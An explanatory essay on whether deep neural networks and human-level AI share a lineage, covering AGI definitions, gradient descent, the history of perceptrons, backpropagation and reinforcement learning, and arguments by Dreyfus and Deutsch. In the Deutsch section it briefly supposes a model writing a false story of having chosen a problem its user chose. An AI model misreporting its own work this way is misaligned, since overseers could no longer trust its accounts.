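# Whether deep neural networks and human-level AI share a technical lineage

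## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Deep learning builds software by training deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many layers. During training, a computer adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Image generators, speech recognisers and chatbots such as ChatGPT are all built this way. Researchers disagree about how deep learning relates to the older goal of human-level AI, a machine that can think about as wide a range of things as a person can. Some regard deep learning as improved pattern recognition that does not bring human-level AI meaningfully closer. Others expect human-level AI to be a large trained neural network, and some of them think it already exists.

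### Human-level AI, AGI and strong AI

People sometimes call the older ambition "hard AI", an informal phrase with no standard definition. Kode Vicious's 2016 magazine column for programmers, *The Chess Player who Couldn't Pass the Salt*, treated "soft and hard", "weak and strong" and "narrow and general" as one distinction. The sense that fits this dispute is human-level AI, meaning a system that can learn and do the range of intellectual work a person can. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) defines it slightly more broadly, as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do.

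"Human-level" is a rough measure. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ greatly in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. Computers also already multiply large numbers far better than anyone, so a machine that at least matched people at everything would exceed them at many things. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) therefore prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as intelligent as people on each important dimension. Neither difficulty matters much to the question of lineage, because whether a future system will contain neural networks does not depend on which person it has to match.

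The common research name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The computer scientist Goertzel popularized the term by using it as the title of a 2005 book of research papers, and later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. It has never had an agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several that are in use. One requires a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, another requires one that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, and a stricter one requires a system that equals the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A machine that did most office jobs about as well as the average employee would meet the typical-human definition but not the strictest one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a psychometric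 definition in *A Definition of AGI*, which divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests of human ability to measure each.

Much of the public argument about AGI depends on this choice. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, speaking personally, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. In an earlier dispute, over a 2023 claim that a language model showed "sparks" of AGI, the two sides largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Musser, in the September 2026 article *AI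 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, adds that people now often confuse generality with level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were general, in the sense that they would attempt almost any task put into words, even though they were barely articulate.

All these definitions concern what a system can do, not how it is built. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Brockman likewise emphasises behaviour and the capacity to learn and adapt, rather than a particular architecture. So the meaning of "human-level AI" does not determine whether such a system would be a neural network.

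"Strong AI" is a more troublesome synonym because it has two meanings. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson used it for human-level AI, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes, but the philosopher John Searle had already given it another meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defined strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains human thought. He used "weak AI" for the more modest claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he could give answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding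 any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Philosophers have disputed that conclusion ever since. Some reply that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. But Searle grants that the performance in his story is perfect. A machine could therefore do all the intellectual work of a person, and so be human-level AI, even if Searle is right that it understands nothing.

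Consciousness is another separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might hold that a program can produce understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language. Whether deep learning leads to human-level AI is a question about what machines can do and how they come to do it, and one can study it without settling whether they understand or are conscious.

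### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, after the nerve cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron takes in numbers through its connections, multiplies each number by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. Training a network means changing its weights.

One neuron is enough to show the procedure. Suppose it receives the inputs 1 and 2, and its weights are 0.5 and −0.2. Its output is

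0.5 × 1 + (−0.2) × 2 = 0.1.

Suppose the correct answer for these inputs is 1. A common measure of the error is half the square of the difference, which comes to ½ × (0.1 − 1)² = 0.405. The training program now works out how steeply this error rises or falls as each weight changes. For this measure the slope equals the difference between output and target, multiplied by the input that the weight acts on:

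- for the first weight, (0.1 − 1) × 1 = −0.9
- for the second weight, (0.1 − 1) × 2 = −1.8

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight will lower the error. The program moves each weight in the direction opposite to its slope, by a small fraction of that slope called the learning rate, say 0.1. The first weight becomes 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59 and the second −0.2 + 0.18 = −0.02. With the same inputs, the neuron now gives 0.59 − 0.04 = 0.55, and the error has dropped to about 0.10. Another step would bring the output to 0.775. The second weight moved twice as far as the first because its input was twice as large, which gave it more influence on the output.

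This is gradient descent, which works without anyone knowing the right weights in advance. A single example is not enough to determine the weights, because many pairs would give an output of 1. A large and varied set of examples narrows the choice.

A deep network arranges neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to its weighted sum, for instance replacing negative results with zero. Without that step, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network, in which early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Programmers do not write in these features, which form during training.

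Weights in the early layers affect the error only through the neurons that come after them. Backpropagation traces that effect by starting from the error at the output and working backwards a layer at a time, multiplying the slopes along each path. If raising an early weight by 0.01 raises its neuron's output by 0.01, and the next neuron triples what it receives, the final output rises by 0.03. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the network, and gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together.

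A large language model learns mostly by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the program adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability. Developers repeat this over an immense collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Musser reports that the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that doing this task well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

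Training by reward usually comes afterwards. The model produces answers, a person or a checking program scores them, and the weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. "Reward" here means a number and doesn't imply that the model enjoys anything. Bengio and colleagues distinguish rewards that reflect human preferences from rewards for answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems or working code. Developers use the second kind to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

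### Two meanings of "pattern recognition"

In the narrow sense, pattern recognition means assigning an output to an input because the input resembles earlier examples. A spam filter does this when it flags a message that shares many words with known spam. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a study of flexible reasoning in people and language models, uses "pattern matching" in much the same sense, for surface associations and the retrieval of responses seen in training. It cites earlier findings that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and that trivial formatting changes can drastically alter a model's accuracy even when the question's meaning stays the same. A system that is good at pattern recognition in this sense may have few other abilities. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) opens with a remark by the computer scientist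 Judea Pearl that eagles and snakes have better vision than any laboratory machine but cannot build a telescope.

The broad sense covers any function fitted to data. Goertzel remarks that whether one regards simple neural networks as AI or as "fancy nonlinear regressors" depends on one's research paradigm. Regression is the statistician's word for fitting a curve to points. Kode Vicious described the commercial AI of 2016 as "a system of statistics run on large data sets". In this sense, the charge is true of every trained network, because training means fitting a function to data. It also rules out very little, because it describes how engineers arrived at the function without specifying what the function does.

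Two networks could be trained on the same million multiplication problems, perhaps by an identical procedure, and still learn different methods. One stores the problems and answers a new one with the answer to the most similar stored problem. Asked for 47 × 86 when it has seen 47 × 85, it returns 3,995. The other learns weights that carry out long multiplication, and it returns the correct answer, 4,042. Both networks do pattern recognition in the broad sense, but only the first does it in the narrow sense.

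"It is only pattern recognition" therefore makes two claims. The broad one follows from the definition of training. The narrow one concerns what training has produced in a given network, and researchers can test it by examining the network's inner workings or by giving it problems unlike those it was trained on. People make a mistake when they establish the broad claim and then draw a conclusion that only the narrow claim would support, such as that the system cannot cope with anything new.

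The word "only" also needs defending. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that both people and language models rely on pattern matching when they reason about everyday causes and effects, because abstracting away from the specifics of a case rarely helps there. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a related case from biology, where fast unconscious routines supply the material that deliberate thought organises. If these papers are right, finding pattern matching in a machine would not by itself show that the machine lacks something people have. Nor would it show that pattern matching is all a mind needs, and the evidence on everyday reasoning does not cover formal problems such as proofs.

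### Three senses of shared lineage

A "shared lineage" may mean that two technologies have a common history, either because the same people or research programmes produced both or because one grew out of the other. It may also mean that the later technology keeps components of the earlier one, or that both work by the same principles, regardless of who built them or what they are made of.

Two technologies can share components, a history or an operating principle without sharing all three. Film and digital cameras have a continuous history and both use lenses and shutters, but film records light through a chemical change in silver salts, while a digital sensor records it as electric charge. Bats and naval sonar both find objects by timing echoes, but they have no common parts or history, since engineers had built sonar before zoologists discovered how bats navigate. Firework rockets and moon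 rockets share an ancestry and an operating principle but almost no components.

The firework also helps explain the comparison between deep learning and climbing trees. A firework gets hardly any nearer the moon than a good climber does, but people could extend its way of gaining height, throwing gas out behind, until it reached the moon, which nobody could do with climbing. On a charitable reading, the comparison with trees is a claim about working principles, so impressive results from deep learning can refute it only if they reveal something about how the networks achieve them.

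For human-level AI, the question about common history is one for historians, who can consult the record of the two research programmes. The question about components is whether a human-level system would contain deep neural networks that do a substantial share of the work. The question about principles is whether its abilities would come from the same things that give today's networks theirs, above all the adjustment of very many weights based on experience. A person can consistently answer yes to one question and no to another. Goertzel argues that improving language models step by step is not a practical route to human-level AI, given the computing power anyone could realistically obtain, but he also thinks language models could form significant parts of a human-level system. His view is therefore compatible with the claim that human-level AI will contain neural networks.

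Four views recur in the debate. The first is that deep learning is separate from building a mind, so success in it does not measure progress towards human-level AI. The second is that neural networks will be part of a human-level system, but designers must add something the networks now lack, such as explicit symbols or a better internal model of the world. The third, most common among people who expect AGI soon, is that larger and better-trained networks are enough. The fourth is that networks and brains, like aircraft and birds, can be built very differently and still work by some of the same principles.

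## How neural networks and the search for a machine mind are historically related

Neural networks are older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, a cell with two inputs, each 0 or 1 and each given a weight of 1, computes a logical "and" if its threshold is 1.5, because it fires only when both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.5, one input is enough to make it fire, so it computes an "or". Networks of these cells can compute any logical function, according to the university course notes *Historical Context and Timeline*. But they did not learn, so their designer had to choose the weights. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a brain might set its own weights by strengthening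 the connection between two nerve cells whenever one repeatedly activates the other.

McCulloch and Pitts offered their model as a tool for neurophysiology, not as a plan for an intelligent machine, as Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) point out in *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI. Alan Turing made that connection five years later in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Using the human brain as his guide, he described "unorganized machines", whose parts start out connected largely at random. He suggested that an infant's cortex is such a machine, and discussed educating these machines with rewards and punishments. In one of his examples, the education continues until the machine is organized much like the ACE, the general-purpose computer he had designed for the laboratory.

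Geoffrey Hinton, a leading figure in the later revival of neural networks, has said that Turing did not believe in symbolic AI and took far more inspiration from the brain. The 1948 report supports the claim about the brain better than the claim about symbolic AI, since Turing apparently saw no conflict between training a network and producing a machine that follows programs. The laboratory did not publish the report in his lifetime, so it had little chance to influence the researchers who came next.

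### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people study the subject for two months the following summer. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves, which is recognisably the goal of human-level AI.

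The 1955 Dartmouth proposal for research on artificial intelligence listed "Neuron Nets" as the third of its seven topics, on how to arrange hypothetical neurons "so as to form concepts". The second topic, on language, started from the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, which is close to what symbolic AI became. Two of the four proposers had already worked on neural networks. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets and had written his doctoral thesis on them, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had simulated them on computers.

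Cardon and colleagues nevertheless hold that John McCarthy and Minsky coined the new term in opposition to neural networks. Their best evidence is McCarthy's 1988 recollection that he wanted to escape the association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and to avoid having to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a "guru". But McCarthy was objecting to Wiener and feedback, and he recalled this three decades later. The 1955 text includes work on neuron nets, and both camps still attended the same large conferences in the early 1960s. It seems more likely that the two approaches started under one name and separated over the following decade.

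### The perceptron and the XOR problem

The perceptron, which the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed from 1957 with money from the US Navy, made neural networks famous. The hardware version, the Mark I, took in images through 400 photoelectric cells. Its weights were adjustable resistors, which electric motors turned as the machine learned. If the perceptron failed to fire when it should have, the motors raised the weights on the active inputs, and if it fired when it should not have, they lowered those weights.

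In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the perceptron should be finished in about a year and would be the first inanimate device to "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings" without anyone training or controlling it. The headline called it an electronic brain. The first celebrated pattern-recognition network was presented to the public as a step towards a machine mind long before anyone had grounds for saying so.

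In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical results on what such machines cannot do. The best-known example is exclusive or, abbreviated XOR, which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single neuron has weights *a* and *b* and fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute XOR it would have to meet four conditions:

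- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *a* > *t*
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *b* > *t*
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

The two middle conditions together require *a* + *b* to be greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must exceed *t*, which violates the last condition. No choice of weights works, however long the training. If the four input pairs are drawn as the corners of a square, a single neuron can only separate them with one straight line. The two corners that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, so no line can separate them from the other two.

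An extra layer solves this problem. One neuron computes "or" and another computes "and", using the thresholds given earlier. A third neuron subtracts the second result from the first and fires if the difference exceeds 0.5. It therefore fires when exactly one input is on, which is XOR.

Minsky and Papert's theorems went beyond XOR. The perceptrons they analysed had a layer of fixed detectors, each examining part of an image, followed by a single layer of adjustable weights. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector examines every input, which defeats the purpose of combining many small observations. They found a similar problem with deciding whether a figure is all in one piece.

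None of this proved that networks with several trainable layers were useless, but no method for training them was widely known. Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output for each neuron it trains, and the examples specify that only for the output layer. Gradient descent did not work either while neurons switched abruptly from 0 to 1, because a small change in a weight usually leaves such a neuron's output unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. Minsky and Papert also thought that extending the perceptron to more layers would prove "sterile", but they had no theorem showing this. Papert (1988) later wrote that their book had shown the limits of perceptrons with one layer, which was much less than the death of neural networks.

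### How symbolic AI took over the name and the goal

Many people took the book to show that neural networks had no future. The sociologist Olazaran, who studied the controversy in a 1996 article, argues that the proofs were open to several interpretations. In his account, this one prevailed because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution, with its own funding and lines of authority, and the interpretation helped to justify it. He finds further support in the way researchers rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

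The dates fit his account. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to papers in the two traditions and found symbolic AI ahead from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, so the shift had begun before the book appeared. Funding had also shifted. Between 1964 and 1974, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA spent on AI research. Rosenblatt died in 1971, his field lost its funding, and those who continued the work were mostly outside AI. The book probably sped up a decline that already had other causes.

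The symbolic approach won out, and its researchers kept the 1955 ambition of building an intelligent machine. Herbert Simon said he and Allen Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, meaning Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in formal logic. Symbolic programs of the 1960s played checkers, proved theorems in geometry and moved objects around simulated rooms. They did badly outside these artificial settings, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought no set of explicit rules could ever overcome that limit. Expert systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s, applying rules gathered from specialists. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 600 rules of the form "if the patient has a fever, then look for an infection".

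Expert systems were useful to some companies, but they were expensive to maintain and much narrower than the machine imagined at Dartmouth. According to Cardon and colleagues, researchers almost stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" after the market for expert systems collapsed.

Meanwhile, engineers had kept the learning methods and dropped most of the claims about minds. Around 1960 Bernard Widrow built Adaline, a single adaptive neuron that learned by the rule worked through in the previous section. Engineers used the same rule in filters that remove echoes from telephone lines. By the 1970s pattern recognition had its own conferences and journals, and its researchers measured success by error rates on tasks such as reading printed characters. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs trained a multi-layer network to read handwritten postal codes, and banks later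 used similar networks to read the amounts on cheques. In the following decades, data scientists used machine learning to filter spam and recommend products, with little concern for whether it counted as AI.

A good deal of deep learning technology matured among people trying to make machines read envelopes more accurately. Someone who regards deep learning as a branch of engineering unrelated to minds can therefore point to a real tradition, but the people who made multi-layer training widely known belonged to a different one.

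### The return of neural networks

In June 1979 Hinton and James Anderson organised a meeting in La Jolla, California, from which an interdisciplinary group of neural-network researchers emerged who wanted to explain human cognition. In 1986 the group published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a name they chose because the older term, "connectionism", had a bad reputation. In their theory, knowledge lies in the strengths of connections, and thinking is the joint activity of many simple units rather than a sequence of rule applications. They wrote that "the currency of our system is not symbols but excitation and inhibition". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn soon objected that such networks could not explain how people build new thoughts out of familiar parts.

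The same group popularised backpropagation, the method of tracing errors backwards through the layers. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams used neurons whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping, which gave gradient descent a slope to follow. Their networks learned to solve XOR, among other problems. Cardon and colleagues list earlier versions of the method by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and LeCun in 1985. But the version that spread came from researchers who hoped to explain the mind, and developers still train deep networks with backpropagation today.

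The revival did not last. From about 1995 to 2007 conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and most machine-learning specialists preferred support-vector machines, which worked well on small datasets and, unlike deep networks, were mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution during training. One computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited the researcher's laboratory. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks with a few colleagues and the support of a Canadian research institute.

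In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Their network's error rate was about ten percentage points lower than that of its nearest rival. The same researcher recalled that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked LeCun whether these networks differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same". This is a second-hand memory of a heated afternoon, and the new network included some technical improvements. But LeCun's answer is fair about the basic method, which had existed for decades before computers were fast enough and datasets large enough for it to work this well.

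By then people were starting to use the phrase "artificial intelligence" again, now for the tradition that most of the field had once rejected. The statistician Michael Jordan remarked in 2018 that Wiener's programme had come to dominate under the name McCarthy coined.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, has a different origin. In *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, Crair (2025) traces it to experiments on animals. Ivan Pavlov showed that dogs would salivate at a bell that regularly preceded food. B. F. Skinner extended the idea from reflexes to behaviour in general, and found that animals repeat an action more often when a reward follows it. He taught pigeons to play simple tunes by rewarding each small step. A 1964 study found that pigeons could learn to peck only at photographs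 with people in them, even partly hidden people, though nobody could have told them a rule for recognising a person.

Psychologists had largely lost interest in this work by the time the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, began reading it in the 1970s. He and Andrew Barto set out to build a complete goal-seeking agent that could explore its surroundings as a rat or pigeon does. Sutton describes their method as basically the psychologists' "instrumental learning", in which an animal learns from the consequences of its actions.

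The pigeons are only one source of reinforcement learning. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook account, traces it to the mathematics of planning under uncertainty, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, and dates the first reinforcement learning programs to 1963. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing, wrote one of them. He had first carried out the procedure with some 300 matchboxes, one for each position in noughts and crosses, filled with coloured beads that stood for moves. He drew a bead at random to choose each move, added beads of the same colours after a win and removed beads after a loss. Over time, the matchboxes came to play well. They contained no neurons, real or artificial, so learning from reward and learning in a neural network are separate inventions that later researchers combined.

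### The revival of the general goal

At the start of the 2000s, few mainstream researchers said they were trying to build a machine with general intelligence. Most of the small group who did were not working on deep networks. Goertzel's designs combined logic with several other methods. Marcus Hutter worked on a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which would need unlimited computing power. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, was Hutter's doctoral student. The group held its first full conference in 2008, four years before deep networks' success in image recognition. The modern AGI programme therefore did not grow out of deep learning, although the two are now hard to separate.

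Neural network research and the search for a machine mind came together in companies. Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. They intended from the start to build general intelligence, and they relied mainly on deep networks trained by reinforcement learning. David Silver, who had studied under Sutton, led the company's work on the game of Go. Sutskever, one of the three winners of the image contest, helped found OpenAI in 2015, which adopted AGI as its explicit goal.

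Neural networks and the search for a machine mind fairly clearly share a historical lineage. Minsky worked on neural networks before he helped to name AI, the researchers who revived backpropagation wanted to explain cognition, and students of Hinton and Sutton went on to lead research at companies that pursue AGI. Deep learning researchers inherited AI's ambitions through this history rather than borrowing them from outside the field for publicity. But the descent was indirect, because the researchers who dominated the field called "artificial intelligence" mostly rejected neural networks for about thirty years.

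Shared ancestry can't settle whether the method is sufficient for human-level AI. Alchemists and early chemists shared apparatus, techniques and sometimes the hope of turning lead into gold, but no chemical method has ever done it. The people at the centre of this history also disagree about what they have achieved. Sutton dismissed talk of "reasoning" in language models as marketing when Crair asked him about it, although his own field, reinforcement learning, supplied the training that developers credit for it. But he and Silver believe that learning from reward is enough to produce most of the abilities that people study in natural intelligence.

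### What AlphaGo and a tool-using model are made of

Current systems combine these lines of work, so asking whether "a neural network" did something can be misleading. One example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. A Go position often allows about 200 moves, so there are about 1.6 billion possible sequences of just four moves. To avoid examining them all, AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. One kind suggested promising moves and was first trained to predict the moves of strong human players. The other estimated which side was likely to win from a given position.

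Reinforcement learning improved the first kind of network through games against earlier versions of itself, and those games supplied examples for the second. During a match, a tree search used the networks' outputs to choose moves. It followed a promising line of moves, evaluated the resulting position, updated its estimate of every move in that line, and repeated this many thousands of times before playing. The search handled exact board positions under written rules, and in that respect it belongs to the symbolic tradition of game-playing programs. Ordinary software stored the rules of Go, managed the clock and divided the work among many processors.

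AlphaGo's closest ancestor may be a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s, which had no neural network. It looked ahead through possible moves and improved its evaluation of positions with experience. By 1961 it could beat Connecticut's state champion, according to *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, combined reinforcement learning with tree search, although Crair describes it as built entirely through reinforcement learning. It started without any human games, received +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, and reached superhuman strength in 40 days. It kept its predecessor's tree search and used it in training as well as in play. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, the network learned to predict the search's choices, and the improved network made the next search better. The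 system needed both parts. When DeepMind tested the trained network without search, it played at roughly the level of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion but was far weaker than the full system. Earlier Go programs that used tree search without deep networks had reached only strong amateur level.

A current reasoning model that can use tools divides the work differently. Its core is one large neural network, which developers trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it had given its R1 model only the right incentives and left it to develop its own strategies. If someone asks such a model for the sum of the first thousand prime numbers, the network writes a short program as text. Ordinary software around the network detects the request, runs the program and adds the result, 3,682,913, to the network's input.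 The network then writes its answer.

In this example, the network chose the method and wrote the program, and software that follows exact rules did the arithmetic. Some of the tools that models call are products of symbolic AI. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* notes that computer algebra systems, which rearrange equations by formal rules, began as an offshoot of AI research. A model that calls one is directly using work from that older tradition.

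Search has also moved into the network itself. AlphaGo's programmers wrote a separate procedure to choose which moves to explore. A reasoning model doesn't need one, because the network can write out an approach, detect a contradiction and start again. Training reinforced this behavior when it led to correct answers. Developers may still add an outer program that requests several attempts and selects among them, so the division of work between the network and the surrounding software varies by product.

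## The view that deep learning is a separate enterprise from building a mind

People who regard deep learning as a separate enterprise can accept most of the history in the previous section, because their claim is about how networks and minds work. They hold that what makes a trained network good at its tasks is not what makes a person intelligent, so improving networks does not bring human-level AI meaningfully closer. The arguments for this view differ greatly in how much they would establish. The comparison with climbing trees is a warning about evidence, while a theorem published in 2024 would, if it applied, rule out learning human-like behaviour from data for the foreseeable future.

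### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the name "first-step fallacy" to a mistake he saw optimistic AI researchers making. They had written programs that did a few limited things, and they inferred that more work of the same kind would lead to a machine that could do everything. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition, in which the mistake is to believe that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said that by the same reasoning the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

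On this view, success at a limited task is evidence of progress towards general intelligence only if the two lie on one continuum, and the success does not show that they do. Anyone who calls a program a first step towards general intelligence is therefore assuming that the continuum exists.

The inference also has a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and a few years later Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. Mitchell finds the same reasoning in claims about later systems. Commentators treated the chess computer Deep Blue as the start of an AI revolution, IBM claimed that Watson was opening a new era of computing, and others presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as progress towards general intelligence.

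But the monkey example persuades only because everyone already knows why climbing fails. Trees stop growing at a little over 100 metres, and a climber needs something to hold on to. Those facts, rather than the low height of the first climb, show that there is a gap. Bar-Hillel's point shows that early success doesn't imply eventual success, but it leaves open whether deep learning is more like climbing or like the firework in the first section, whose method people could extend.

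Hubert Dreyfus suggested that the gap was common sense. But he was criticizing programs that followed hand-written rules, and his doubt that rules could ever capture everyday know-how does not automatically extend to networks that learn without them. Mitchell therefore adds evidence about networks, especially "shortcut learning", in which a network gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. If most photographs of cows in a training set show grass, a network can score well by detecting grass but will miss a cow on a beach. Even so, she wrote in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more data would fix such problems or something more fundamental was missing.

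A long series of advances by one method would count against the argument. A single advance doesn't show that a method can reach human-level AI, but repeated advances with no apparent limit would make a continuum between narrow and general intelligence more likely. Mitchell's three examples already differ in this respect. Deep Blue's chess-specific search led to little outside games, whereas OpenAI and its competitors extended much the same method used for GPT-3 to build successors that can do far more. The strongest evidence would be networks that reliably apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations, since Mitchell regards that ability as fundamental to human learning.

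### Deutsch on explanations and the choice of problems

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, believes he knows what separates AI from AGI. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), he argued that AGI is inevitable but very hard to achieve, that there is no sign it is imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He added that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI. He also holds that AGIs would be people, so restricting what they may think would be slavery.

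An engineer who builds a spam filter decides in advance what the program is for, then improves it by making it do that more reliably. Deutsch thinks that choosing the purpose, which the engineer does for the program, is the essential part of human thinking. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning given motivations into actions. He describes science in a similar way, as noticing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing those guesses, and he denies that scientists extract theories from data.

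His conclusion depends on two premises. The first is that a mind creates explanations and chooses its own problems, and the second is that AI developers try to improve programs at tasks somebody else has chosen. If both are true, developers could improve their programs indefinitely without giving them either ability. They might even remove these abilities, because most customers would consider a spam filter broken if it started working on a different problem.

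Astronomy shows why someone might separate explanation from prediction. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by combining circular motions around the Earth. They could improve the fit by adding more circles, but they would never have learned from doing so that the planets orbit the Sun.

Deutsch does not think that anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. He says we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test that takes this into account. Suppose a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder.

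This is a significant concession, because GPT-8 would, judging by its name, descend from the language models behind ChatGPT. If Deutsch would accept such a system as generally intelligent, he is predicting that trained networks won't create explanations, rather than ruling it out by definition. A network that passed Altman's test would prove that prediction wrong.

Language models learn from many scientists' accounts of their own discoveries, so a model could write a plausible story about choosing a problem that its user had actually chosen. A judge in this test would therefore want records of what the system did beforehand, including the problems it considered and dropped.

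Critics can also question how sharp Deutsch's contrast is. People choose their problems, but evolution, parents and teachers shaped the preferences that guide their choices. Developers can also tell a program to look for a worthwhile problem instead of giving it one. Today's products wait for instructions partly because customers pay for products that do, so their waiting is weak evidence about what networks could do. A reasoning model that abandons a faulty approach and tries another is doing something like guessing and criticising on a small scale, though usually on a problem that somebody else set.

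An opposite purpose also does not imply a different mechanism. Armies train recruits to carry out orders and universities train students to question what they hear, but both rely on the same kind of brain. Even if Deutsch is right that obedient programs are not minds, human-level AI could still consist largely of neural networks trained differently.

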